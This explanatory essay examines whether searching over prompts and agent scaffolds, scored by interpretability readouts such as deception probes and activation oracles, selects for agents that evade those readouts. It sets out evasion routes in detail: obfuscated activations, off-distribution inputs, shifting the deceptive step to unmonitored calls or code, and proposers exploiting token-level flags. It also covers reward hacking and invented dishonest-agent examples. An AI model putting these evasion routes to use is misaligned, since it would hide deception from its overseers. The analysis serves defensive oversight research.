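# Selecting prompts and agent scaffolds by a model's internal states, and whether the search learns to evade the readout

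## How prompts and agent designs are searched, and how internal readouts can score them

A large language model is a program that continues text by passing it through a stack of layers. The layers use weights, numbers that are fixed after training, to compute activations, numbers that depend on the input. Most working systems also have a scaffold, the program around the model that writes its prompts, gives it tools and memory, and decides the order of its calls. Much of the literature calls the scaffold a harness.

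Developers can improve such a system by changing the weights or the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to classify work on self-improving agents, and describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. Frozen-model search automates scaffold changes. A program tries many prompts or scaffolds around a model whose weights stay fixed, and keeps the ones that score best.

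Searches over prompts and agent designs nearly always score candidates by task success. The score could also include a readout, meaning any tool that turns a model's activations into a score or a description. A company might want a customer-service agent that closes tickets with no internal sign of deceiving the customer, or a safety test that the model does not recognise as a test (recognising one is called evaluation awareness). Updating a model's weights against a readout can leave a model that still misbehaves while its activations look harmless. Selecting prompts and scaffolds applies a different kind of pressure, and whether it leads to the same result depends on how the searches and the readouts work.

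### The search loop

The basic cycle is short. A proposer, nowadays usually a language model, writes candidates. The system runs each candidate on some tasks, a scoring function grades the runs, and the better candidates become the starting point for the next proposals. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, write the quantity to maximise for a prompt p as

V(p) = average of s(f_p(x), y) over the validation examples (x, y),

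where f_p is the model running under prompt p and s grades its answer between 0 and 1. Only p varies.

The standard example is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start from a system with simple prompts and a fixed budget of runs, and proceed as follows:

1. Split the training examples into a feedback set and a comparison set. Put the original system into the candidate pool and score it on the comparison set.
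2. Pick a candidate from the pool, and pick one of its prompts to revise. A system can contain several prompts, and GEPA takes them in turn.
3. Run the candidate on a small batch from the feedback set. A feedback function returns a number together with text, such as compiler errors or the rubric items that the answer failed.
4. Give a language model the current prompt, the transcripts, the scores and the text feedback, and have it write a revised prompt.
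5. Run the revised system on the same batch. If its average score has not risen, discard it. If it has, add it to the pool and score it on the whole comparison set.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best average on the comparison set.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to step 2. For each comparison example, GEPA records which candidates have the top score. It drops any candidate that another one dominates, then samples from the rest in proportion to the number of examples on which each leads. So a prompt with a mediocre average can still be a parent if nothing beats it on a handful of examples. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, Pareto sampling gained 12.44 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.05 for always revising the current best. If a readout supplied the scores, a candidate that looked unusually clean on a few examples, for whatever reason,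 would be used to produce new ones.

GEPA also needs fewer runs than training. Over six tasks, it raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.23 to 54.85, using between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs per task. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that updates the weights, reached 48.91 with 24,000 runs per task. GEPA uses most of its runs to compare candidates and few to generate ideas. Zhou and Cheng also point out that, in the original loop, a batch on which the parent makes no mistakes produces no revision, and a rejected revision uses up runs without enlarging the pool.

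The search loop works the same way whatever the score measures. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by searching for prompts that lower accuracy while still stating the task correctly. The search found an instruction padded with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. This instruction cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to end its responses with the literal answer placeholder from the instructions, a failure nobody had suggested.

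### When the candidate is a whole scaffold

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) traces how the search widened from tools such as DSPy, which optimise prompts, to STOP, ADAS and AFlow, which search over the agent's program itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, also searches over programs. The formal problem is almost the same, except that the search is now for the program H that maximises the expected reward when the fixed model runs inside it.

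A program can control what text reaches the model, how many times the model is called, what each call contains, and which steps ordinary code handles instead. The proposer also has far more to learn from. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), it is a coding agent with a folder containing the source code, scores and full execution traces of every earlier candidate. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round. A typical run evaluates about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds, and the model inside them stays frozen throughout.

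Most of the benefit came from the traces. On a text-classification task, candidates from a proposer with only code and scores had a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding written summaries raised that to 34.9%, and adding the raw traces raised it to 50.0%. This suggests that, in a search that uses a readout, the form in which the proposer sees the readout could matter a lot. The proposer's folder could contain a single number per candidate or a token-by-token record of where the readout flagged something. A capable proposer could learn much more about the readout from the record.

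Later systems change the search method more than the scoring method. *HarnessFlow* (2026) arranges complete scaffolds in a tree, each derived from one parent, and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which branch to extend. It beat Meta-Harness by an average of 3.95 percentage points over six benchmarks. A validation score guides the search, so it works only where an automatic grader exists. *StarHarness* (2026) does more to prevent leakage by dividing tasks into search tasks that the proposer can read, selection tasks hidden from the proposer, and a holdout for the final evaluation.

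Such a split protects against scaffolds that merely fit the search tasks, but not against a flawed scoring readout, because the same readout would score all the groups. Protecting against that flaw also requires a held-out readout, which checks the search's result but never influences the search.

### Four kinds of readout

**Linear probes.** At one layer and one token position, the activation is a vector h of several thousand numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes

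score = w·h + b,

where the weights w and the offset b come from fitting labelled examples, say honest and deceptive answers. Geometrically, the probe measures how far h lies along one direction. This gives a score per token, and someone has to decide how to combine them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the usual options: the mean over tokens, the maximum, the last token alone, or the highest mean within a sliding window. Its probes read a single layer, number 31 of 80, in Llama-3.3-70B. The choice of pooling is easy to overlook and affects what a search can do. Suppose ten deceptive tokens score 8 each and all others score 0. In a 100-token answer the mean is 0.8, and in a 1,000-token answer it is 0.08, with the deception word for word the same.

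A threshold turns a readout's score into an alarm. Recall at 1% false positives is the share of true cases that a readout catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set their threshold on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, and their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. They still judged that performance too weak for a robust defence against deception. Probes can also be used without access to the acting agent's activations. For agents on long tool-using tasks, *AgentDecept* (2026) replays each finished trajectory through one frozen model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trains its probes on the activations from the replay. The probes' scores therefore depend on the recorded text, not on the agent's activations while it acted.

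*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) warns that even an accurate probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. A probe's performance can also depend on the system prompt. Across 2,000 deception probes, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in performance to system prompt design, more than to training data, layer or pooling. That study did not involve scaffold search, but its result is a reason for care in any search that rewrites system prompts.

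**The Jacobian lens**, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it. For each layer, one measures how a small nudge to the activation would shift the model's final layer at the same and all later positions, and averages this effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J, and the readout is

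lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

with W the model's own map from its final layer to its vocabulary. Sorting the output gives a ranked word list. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five under an instruction to introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and in roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise. A search needs a number, which one can get by adding up the probability that the lens gives to a chosen set of words.

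**Natural language autoencoders** describe an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. A verbalizer turns the activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Their autoencoders recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations. The descriptions usually get the broad theme right but can invent details, such as naming a king whom a text about a dynasty never mentions. An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. In a synthetic test with known answers, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the verbalizer and reconstructor consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction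 depended on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders and found little evidence of them. Each description covers one token position at one layer; *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. Scoring a whole transcript therefore requires sampling tokens and using a second model to grade the descriptions.

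An **activation oracle** is a language model, usually a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study, that takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, add the studied activations at those positions, rescaled to match the size of the oracle's own, and append a question in plain English. They train on about a million examples, which cover questions on hidden system prompts, yes/no classification, and guessing the text before or after the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that oracle training needs questions with known answers, whereas an autoencoder checks its text against the activation itself. In 21% of cases, Karvonen and colleagues recovered a secret word that a model had learned never to state, compared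 with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Their oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when confidence is low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rephrasing the question moved their own oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools can detect a state that the model never mentions. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its final answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and to leave that recognition out of its reasoning. The sign therefore labels each prompt by whether the model recognised it as an evaluation. They then tried ten linear probes, 22 scores derived from the J-lens, and activation oracles, all reading activations from before the sign appears. None recovered the label reliably. Every readout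 was fitted on the original model and applied to the fine-tuned one, which may have made the tools less accurate, but the test cues were conspicuous, which should have helped. For evaluation awareness, at least, a search using these readouts would be selecting on an unreliable score.

### Putting the readout into the score

The simplest combination subtracts the readout from the task score:

combined score = task success − λ × readout,

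where λ sets how much the readout counts. Take an invented agent that reports to customers on finished jobs, and let the readout be the share of its runs that a deception probe flags.

| Candidate | Task success | Share flagged | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting scaffold) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.620 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.565 | 0.670 |

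At λ = 0.5 the search keeps B, which trades four points of success for far fewer alarms. At λ = 0.2 it keeps C. The switch comes at λ = 0.32, and there is no principled way to decide which side of that value to choose. A developer can avoid the choice by keeping every candidate that no other beats on both success and alarms, as Lee and colleagues do for accuracy and cost. That rule keeps B and C but drops A, because C is better on both measures.

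What the table leaves out is how B got from 40% flagged to 10%. There are four quite different possibilities.

B may have caused a **genuine change**. Perhaps its prompt tells the agent to report failed jobs as failed, so the agent lies less often and there is less to flag. The same can happen with evaluation awareness. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the awareness measured by their autoencoder was equal or lower on all eleven, though some of the differences were within noise. A more realistic prompt gives fewer cues that the model is being tested, so the drop was probably real.

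B may produce **obfuscated activations**. In that case, the agent lies as often as before, but under B's wording its activations during a lie fall on the harmless side of the probe's threshold. A linear probe measures only one direction among thousands, so a prompt only has to push h backwards along w without changing whatever produces the lie. Such prompts are plausible because models can control their own activations to some extent when instructed to.

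Or B produces an **off-distribution reading**. Its prompts make the conversation so unlike the probe's training data that neither a high nor a low score means much. Searches that optimise an internal quantity do produce strange text. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a prompt search that maximises chosen features inside a model to show what those features respond to, and one winning prompt for a pair of features contains the words "Avengers is bits". The strangeness should not be overstated, since human ratings of the prompts' interpretability rose with the activation they achieved (r = 0.645). This case is also hard to distinguish from obfuscation. The model still lies in both, and they differ in whether the readout would be trustworthy on inputs of that kind.

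Finally, B may have moved the work to **a place the readout does not cover**. If the probe reads only the call that writes the final message, a scaffold can move the decision about what to tell the customer to an earlier call, or put the misleading sentence in a template in ordinary code, which has no activations. A prompt alone can shift work between token positions. Gaps in coverage also arise without search pressure. On a blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder registered less evaluation awareness than the model had openly stated, apparently because they sampled only fifty tokens from a response of several thousand. The choice of layer also affects what the readout detects. In a model trained to exploit its grader's biases, the output of an autoencoder just before the midpoint mentioned grader bias, but the output of one two-thirds of the way through did not.

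### What a search can change, and what it cannot

A model's activations can be written as h = F(x; θ), where x is the text that reaches the model and θ is its weights. Training changes θ, so the same text produces different activations afterward, possibly along the directions that a probe measures. Frozen-model search changes only x and the program that assembles it. The same text still produces the same activations, so a probe that worked on that text still works. The readout can fail only if the search moves to inputs, calls or positions where it was never reliable.

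So everything the search has learned is stored outside the model, in the prompts, the scaffold's code, and the proposer's context (the transcripts, scores and notes from which it writes the next candidate). People can read all of this, and deleting the scaffold restores the old system, which are advantages over a change spread across billions of weights. But people can read a prompt without knowing how it affects the model. The instruction about honey and dolphins looks merely silly, and few readers would have guessed that it lowers accuracy by 66 points.

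*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether improving a scaffold, without changing the model, solves new tasks or solves the same tasks more often. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, it mostly solved the same tasks more often. The original scaffold solved 53 tasks at least once in 64 attempts. The optimised one solved 49 of these and 7 others, and the 49 accounted for 21 of the 25 points gained in single-attempt accuracy. By analogy, a search scored on an internal readout would mainly increase the frequency of things the model already does occasionally, including any way of computing an answer that evades the readout. When the scaffold controls what text the model sees, however, a search can produce quite new behaviour. On one question about a film's producer, the original scaffold never retrieved the needed page in 128 attempts, while the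 optimised one retrieved it in 125.

The separation between searching for scaffolds and training weights breaks down if a selected scaffold's outputs later become training data. Kim and colleagues mention self-training on generated solutions as one use for scaffold gains, and *CoTrace* (2026) already alternates the two steps, searching for a scaffold, updating the model, then searching again against the new model's failures. If the search score in such a system included a readout, the transcripts passed on to training would be those that scored well on it. If some of them scored well by evading the readout, training could build the evasion into the weights even though nobody trained against the readout directly, and deleting the scaffold would no longer remove it.

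The searches described here that optimise agents all score candidates on task performance, and some also score cost. *ADAPT* comes closest to scoring on internals, but it searches over single prompts with no task to perform. Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that used a readout in the score for a full scaffold search and then checked the winner with held-out readouts, though such an experiment may exist on a blog or inside a company.

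## What theory predicts when a search selects on an imperfect readout

Many alignment researchers consider it dangerous to train a model's weights against a readout. Matt MacDermott, who works on AI safety, argues that using the same readout only to accept or reject finished systems is very different. A forum post, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning), restates his argument. Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training an AI, and 10% of them produce an aligned system, one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer tries ideas at random until a system passes. Out of 100 systems, 9 of the 10 aligned ones would pass, and so would 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

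Now suppose the developer adds the test to the training objective, and that a small change in the weights is enough to make any misaligned system that fails the test pass it while staying misaligned. Training will tend to find that change, so nearly every system will pass, and the probability that a passing system is aligned will stay near 10%. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a sentence will find people who know French, but a poster offering a fortune for the translation will attract people with a translation app.

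He concedes that real validation is not random resampling, because developers look at earlier scores when they choose what to try next, and they usually want the highest score, not just a pass. He still thinks validation is much closer to resampling than gradient descent is. He also concedes that a weak test achieves little. If 1% of systems are aligned and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the probability that a system is aligned to about 2%.

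### The reply, and how both arguments apply to prompts

One published reply rejects the clean division between detectors for training and detectors for validation. Ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment, and what matters is the combined effect of two quantities:

odds of alignment after passing = (P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)) × odds of alignment before the test

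Both factors on the right depend on how the developer produced the system. In MacDermott's example the ratio is 9 and the starting odds are 1 to 9, which gives even odds. Suppose that training on the test makes every system pass, so that the ratio falls to 1, but also raises the aligned share to 60%. A passing system is then aligned with probability 60%, compared with 50% in the original example. If training raises the share only to 30%, the developer would have done better to keep the test out of training. The reply also questions whether the attempts are independent. When the same people come up with all the ideas, repeated failures should lower confidence in the remaining ones.

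Prompt search resembles resampling in that it computes no gradient through the readout, so nothing automatically points from a failing prompt to the nearest passing one. But a proposer like GEPA's works from earlier winners and the feedback on them. If that feedback is only a pass or fail, it gives the proposer little guidance, and MacDermott's arithmetic is a fair first guess. If the feedback also shows which sentence the probe flagged, the proposer can target that sentence and may reword it while leaving the lie in place. It may also add an instruction to admit failed jobs, which would raise the honest share, as the reply allows.

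The evidence is mixed on whether prompt search benefits mainly from drawing more candidates or from learning from its results. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) compared ways of accepting new prompts on a logic task called Web of Lies. Checking five variants per step on validation data clearly beat accepting each new prompt unchecked (p = 0.0014), but checking a single variant did not (p = 0.44). So most of the benefit, at least in that configuration, came from having more draws. Meta-Harness's candidates, however, improved greatly with execution traces, which suggests that its search does learn from its results.

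### A search over 1,000 candidates

Even if the search learns nothing, MacDermott's arithmetic fails when the search picks the top scorer. In an invented pool of 1,000 prompts for an agent that reports to customers on finished jobs, 100 prompts are dishonest. These have higher task success than the honest ones because customers accept reports of success. The readout flags 90 of the dishonest prompts and none of the honest ones, and each flag lowers a prompt's score by 0.50.

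| Type of prompt | Number | Task success | Penalty | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 900 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Dishonest, flagged | 90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dishonest, unflagged | 10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

Of the 910 unflagged prompts, 900 are honest, so one picked at random has a 98.9% chance of being honest, but the top-scoring prompt is certain to be dishonest. Increasing the penalty doesn't change this, because the penalty never applies to the ten evasive prompts (dishonest but unflagged).

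A search is more likely to return an evasive candidate when it samples more candidates. Each independent draw has a 1% chance of being evasive, and the search always selects an evasive candidate if there is one, so it returns one with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ after n draws.

| Independent draws | Dishonest winner, task score only | Dishonest winner, readout included |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.2% | 6.8% |
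| 60 | 99.8% | 45.3% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 99.3% |

Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate, a method that picks among rewritten prompts by a probe's score, uses seven draws. A typical Meta-Harness run includes about 60 scaffolds, although these are not independent draws.

In this example, including the readout in the score never makes the winner worse than selecting on the task score alone, and in small searches it helps a great deal. But a clean reading can stop being good evidence of honesty after the search. An unflagged candidate has a 98.9% chance of being honest before selection, but only a 0.7% chance if it won a 500-draw search. Even if including the readout in the score was a good idea, a developer who then cites the same readout as evidence of honesty has made a serious mistake.

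The result also depends heavily on the 0.20 advantage that dishonesty brings. If dishonest prompts had a task success of 0.65, the search would return an honest one unless every draw was dishonest. A different selection rule would also help. If the developer took the first candidate to score at least 0.70, which is again MacDermott's resampling, it would be honest 98.9% of the time. But nobody knows in advance how high honest candidates can score.

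*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves a general version of this. The pipeline it studies draws N answers, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. If a share q of draws is unsafe, passes the filter, and outscores every safe answer, the pipeline returns an unsafe answer with probability at least 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. When q is 1%, this lower bound is 0.63 for 100 draws and 0.99 for 500. The probability also tends to 1 as N grows if unsafe answers that pass the filter outscore only some of the safe ones, provided they become more and more common relative to safe answers as the reward threshold rises. This holds however accurate the filter is on average.

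The effect was much smaller in their experiment with real models. They drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 prompts meant to elicit harmful content, filtered the answers with the safety classifier Llama Guard, and used a separate classifier to judge which were really unsafe. When the reward model Beaver ranked the answers, the share of top-ranked answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. When they replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same answers and filter decisions, the share fell to 6.8%. The filter made the same errors in both runs, and the only difference was whether the ranking favoured the unsafe answers that had got through, which is what the 0.20 advantage represents in the invented pool.

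Wachi and colleagues also show that a gentler selection rule, which stays close to the distribution of filtered answers, limits the unsafe share to a bound that does not grow with N. This guarantee covers the worst case, so the gentler rule can still do worse than plain maximisation in a particular case. Under Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain maximisation.

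### How far best-of-n selection moves a distribution

Best-of-n selection draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers often measure its strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of outputs after and before selection. This is the average, over the outputs that selection produces, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each output's probability. The divergence is in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if selection leaves the distribution unchanged.

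The standard formula is

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive the limit by ranking all possible candidates by score and giving each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a random draw has a uniformly distributed position. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density gives exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.09 nats for n = 7 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so drawing over a hundred times as many candidates raises the limit by less than five nats.

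The formula is only an upper bound, though the literature treated it as an equality for years. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this, showing that the two can differ because real outputs are discrete and a search can draw the same one repeatedly. In its simplest counterexample, there are two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better one certain, a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The invented pool shows the same gap. If the search breaks ties at random, selecting the best of seven draws produces a shift of only 0.16 nats. Selecting the best of 1,000 produces a shift of 4.60 nats, just below the maximum possible when ten prompts out of a thousand always win.

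A small divergence is not reassuring by itself, since a shift of 0.16 nats can make evasive winners nearly seven times as common as they were in the pool. The same derivation gives a bound that is more useful for safety. Because the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, best-of-n selection can make any kind of candidate at most n times as common as it was among the draws. If one prompt in a million is evasive, selecting the best of a thousand independent draws returns an evasive one at most 0.1% of the time.

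### A proposer that learns from earlier scores

All of this requires n independent draws from one fixed distribution. A search like GEPA violates this from the second candidate on, because the proposer's input includes earlier candidates' scores, so each new candidate comes from a different distribution. The number of candidates then no longer limits how far the search can move.

An idealised proposer shows how far a search that learns can depart from independent sampling. Suppose it draws seven candidates and learns so well from the result that its next seven come from the distribution of best-of-seven winners. The best of those is distributed like the best of 49 original draws, and the winner of a third round like the best of 343, though the search has evaluated only 21 candidates. Compared with 21 independent draws, perfect learning raises the chance of an evasive winner in the invented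 pool from 19.0% to 96.8%, and the bound on the shift from 2.09 to 4.84 nats. No real proposer could infer a whole distribution from a single winner. But a proposer that works out what the readout responds to could go further than this model allows, because it could write prompts that the starting distribution would practically never produce.

A version of this problem arises in statistics when test data are reused. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers an analyst who tests a series of hypotheses on the same data, choosing each in light of earlier results. If any candidate fixed in advance has a chance β of looking much better on the data than it really is, then after k bits of feedback the chance that the next candidate misleads the analyst is at most 2ᵏ × β, because the analyst could have received at most 2ᵏ different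 sets of feedback. When β is one in a million, ten bits of feedback raise this bound to about 0.1%, and twenty bits raise it above 1, where it guarantees nothing. A pass-or-fail result gives one bit of feedback, and a folder of execution traces holds millions.

Their remedy is to reveal less about the held-back data. One of their algorithms, Thresholdout, returns only a confirmation when the analyst's result on the training data agrees with the held-back data, and adds noise to its answer when the two disagree. The designer of a readout-scored search could do something similar by giving the proposer coarse scores and no token-level flags. The proposer would then learn less about the readout, but also less about how to make the agent honest.

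Worst-case results of this kind can exaggerate the danger. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), a designer who has seen the scores of i − 1 earlier models on N test items can raise the i-th model's measured accuracy by an amount of order √(i/N), but only through a deliberate attack. Ordinary practice does less harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that about 60% of searches over training settings showed no harm from repeated validation, and it cites a study of Kaggle machine-learning competitions that found little overfitting to reused test sets. When researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, accuracy dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that small differences between the old and new images largely explain the drops.

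These findings support MacDermott's view that overfitting to validation data is a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data, but they only partly apply to readouts. The labels in an image benchmark are mostly right, and the risk is that a finite sample of them is unrepresentative. A readout can be consistently wrong about a prompt, and more test data does not correct that error. In the invented pool, the ten evasive prompts would still score 0.90 after a million more test conversations.

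### How much of the winner's gain is noise

Both finite samples and faulty readouts put error into the score, and selection favours candidates whose errors are flattering. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse: the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the simplest case. Let the measured score be the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. Then, on average,

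true gain = measured gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where both gains are relative to the average candidate. If signal and noise have equal variance, half of the winner's expected gain is noise.

Suppose true quality and error each have a standard deviation of 0.10. The top scorer among seven candidates will score about 0.19 above average but be only about 0.10 better. The top scorer among 1,000 will score 0.46 above average and be 0.23 better. With noise of this kind, a larger search widens the gap between the winner's score and its true quality, but it also finds a better winner.

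Several recent papers found this inflation in prompt search. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) ran GEPA on two text-classification tasks, TREC and Banking 77. With 64 validation examples, the returned prompt's validation accuracy exceeded its accuracy on fresh data by 4.5 points on TREC and 12.7 on Banking 77. With 256 examples, the excess was 0.0 and 5.2 points. The real improvement was no smaller with 64 examples than with 256, which fits the formula, where the winning prompt is good but its score is inflated. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) studied an agent whose prompts were selected on only 24 tasks. It reports an excess of 0.034 to 0.160, depending on the random seed, and attributes it mainly to the winner's curse.

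The curse can also account for the whole gain. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) calculated how much GEPA would appear to gain on a question-answering task if its nine fully tested candidates were all equally good. The median apparent gain was 2.6 points, while the actual search gained 1.3. On a mathematics benchmark in the same study, the validation gain was 6.0 points, above the range that noise would explain, and the gain on fresh problems was 4.36 points. These searches all selected on task scores. A readout that varies from one conversation to the next would add its own noise.

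The gentle outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. When large errors are very rare (a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal), loosening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. When extreme errors are more common (a heavy tail), some policies reach an arbitrarily high score while being no better than the original model, because nearly all of the score is error. The paper also measures actual reward models and finds errors consistent with light tails. It does not examine activation probes, whose errors might be distributed quite differently on the odd text that a prompt search can produce. Errors can also do damage without a heavy tail. In the invented pool, the error is never more than 0.50, but it falls only on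 dishonest prompts, which already have the highest task scores.

### What happened when researchers optimised against reward models

The most thorough evidence on selecting on a flawed score comes from reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement as their measure of true quality. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised answers to score well on the proxies, using best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold score changed.

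Under both methods the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. They call the decline overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and then declines. A curve fitted to best-of-n searches of up to 1,000 answers also predicted the results of a search of 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline. Normally distributed noise cannot produce a decline, because by the formula above the true score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to what amounts to off-distribution readings, as optimisation moves the answers away from the proxy's training data.

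The comparison between the two methods complicates MacDermott's argument. Selection left the weights alone and still overoptimised. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for the same effect, but the two methods look alike when plotted by proxy score, and reinforcement learning even reached a higher gold score at its peak. Selection was therefore not clearly the safer way to use a flawed score here. But MacDermott's example relies on a test that tiny weight changes can defeat, which this setting lacks. A linear probe may be closer to such a test than a reward model is, because it reads only a single direction.

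*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that train directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proved that under best-of-n selection the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their algorithm HedgeTune finds the n at the peak, if there is one, but it needs examples with known true rewards. To use it in a search scored by a readout, a developer would have to know for some candidates whether the agent really lied.

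In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how far optimisation against a proxy trained on M comparisons remains useful. In their model, the best attainable true gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Beyond K ≈ log M, further optimisation adds risk and no benefit. They tested this with proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the square-root-log curve fitted the peak gains with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √log M rises by only about 40%. If probes behave similarly, labelling more examples of deception would extend the safe range of a search only slowly. Aouad and colleagues leave open the case in which data collection adapts as it goes.

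*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares reward hacking across weights, selection and prompts. It points out that an optimiser does not need to represent the evaluator's weakness, since repeatedly keeping the high scorers is enough to concentrate on the evaluator's mistakes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which competently pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective ends in catastrophe, although random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the optimiser's capability by the right amount produces good outcomes. Both results favour weak searches over strong ones, whatever the search changes.

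### What the theory leaves open

Every calculation for the invented pool assumed that 1% of candidates are evasive, but no theorem gives that number, and the risk depends heavily on it. A search has an even chance of drawing at least one evasive candidate after about 69 independent draws if the share is 1%, about 690 if it is 0.1%, and about 6,900 if it is 0.01%. A search over 60 scaffolds would be risky in the first case and fairly safe in the last, provided the draws were independent.

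Measuring the share of evasive candidates directly takes many samples. To keep the chance of drawing an evasive candidate in a 500-draw search below 5%, the share must be below about one in 10,000. Showing that with 95% confidence requires testing about 30,000 random candidates and finding none evasive, and the developer must check the agent's honesty for each one without using the readout. Testing a few hundred candidates and finding none evasive would show only that the share is below about 1%.

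The relation between evasion and task success is just as uncertain. Wachi and colleagues reversed the trend in their experiment by changing only the reward model, so a readout's error rate alone does not determine the outcome. If an agent gains nothing by lying, evasive prompts have no advantage in the search except avoiding the penalty. If lying does help the agent, even a very accurate readout will miss some useful lies, which a long search can find.

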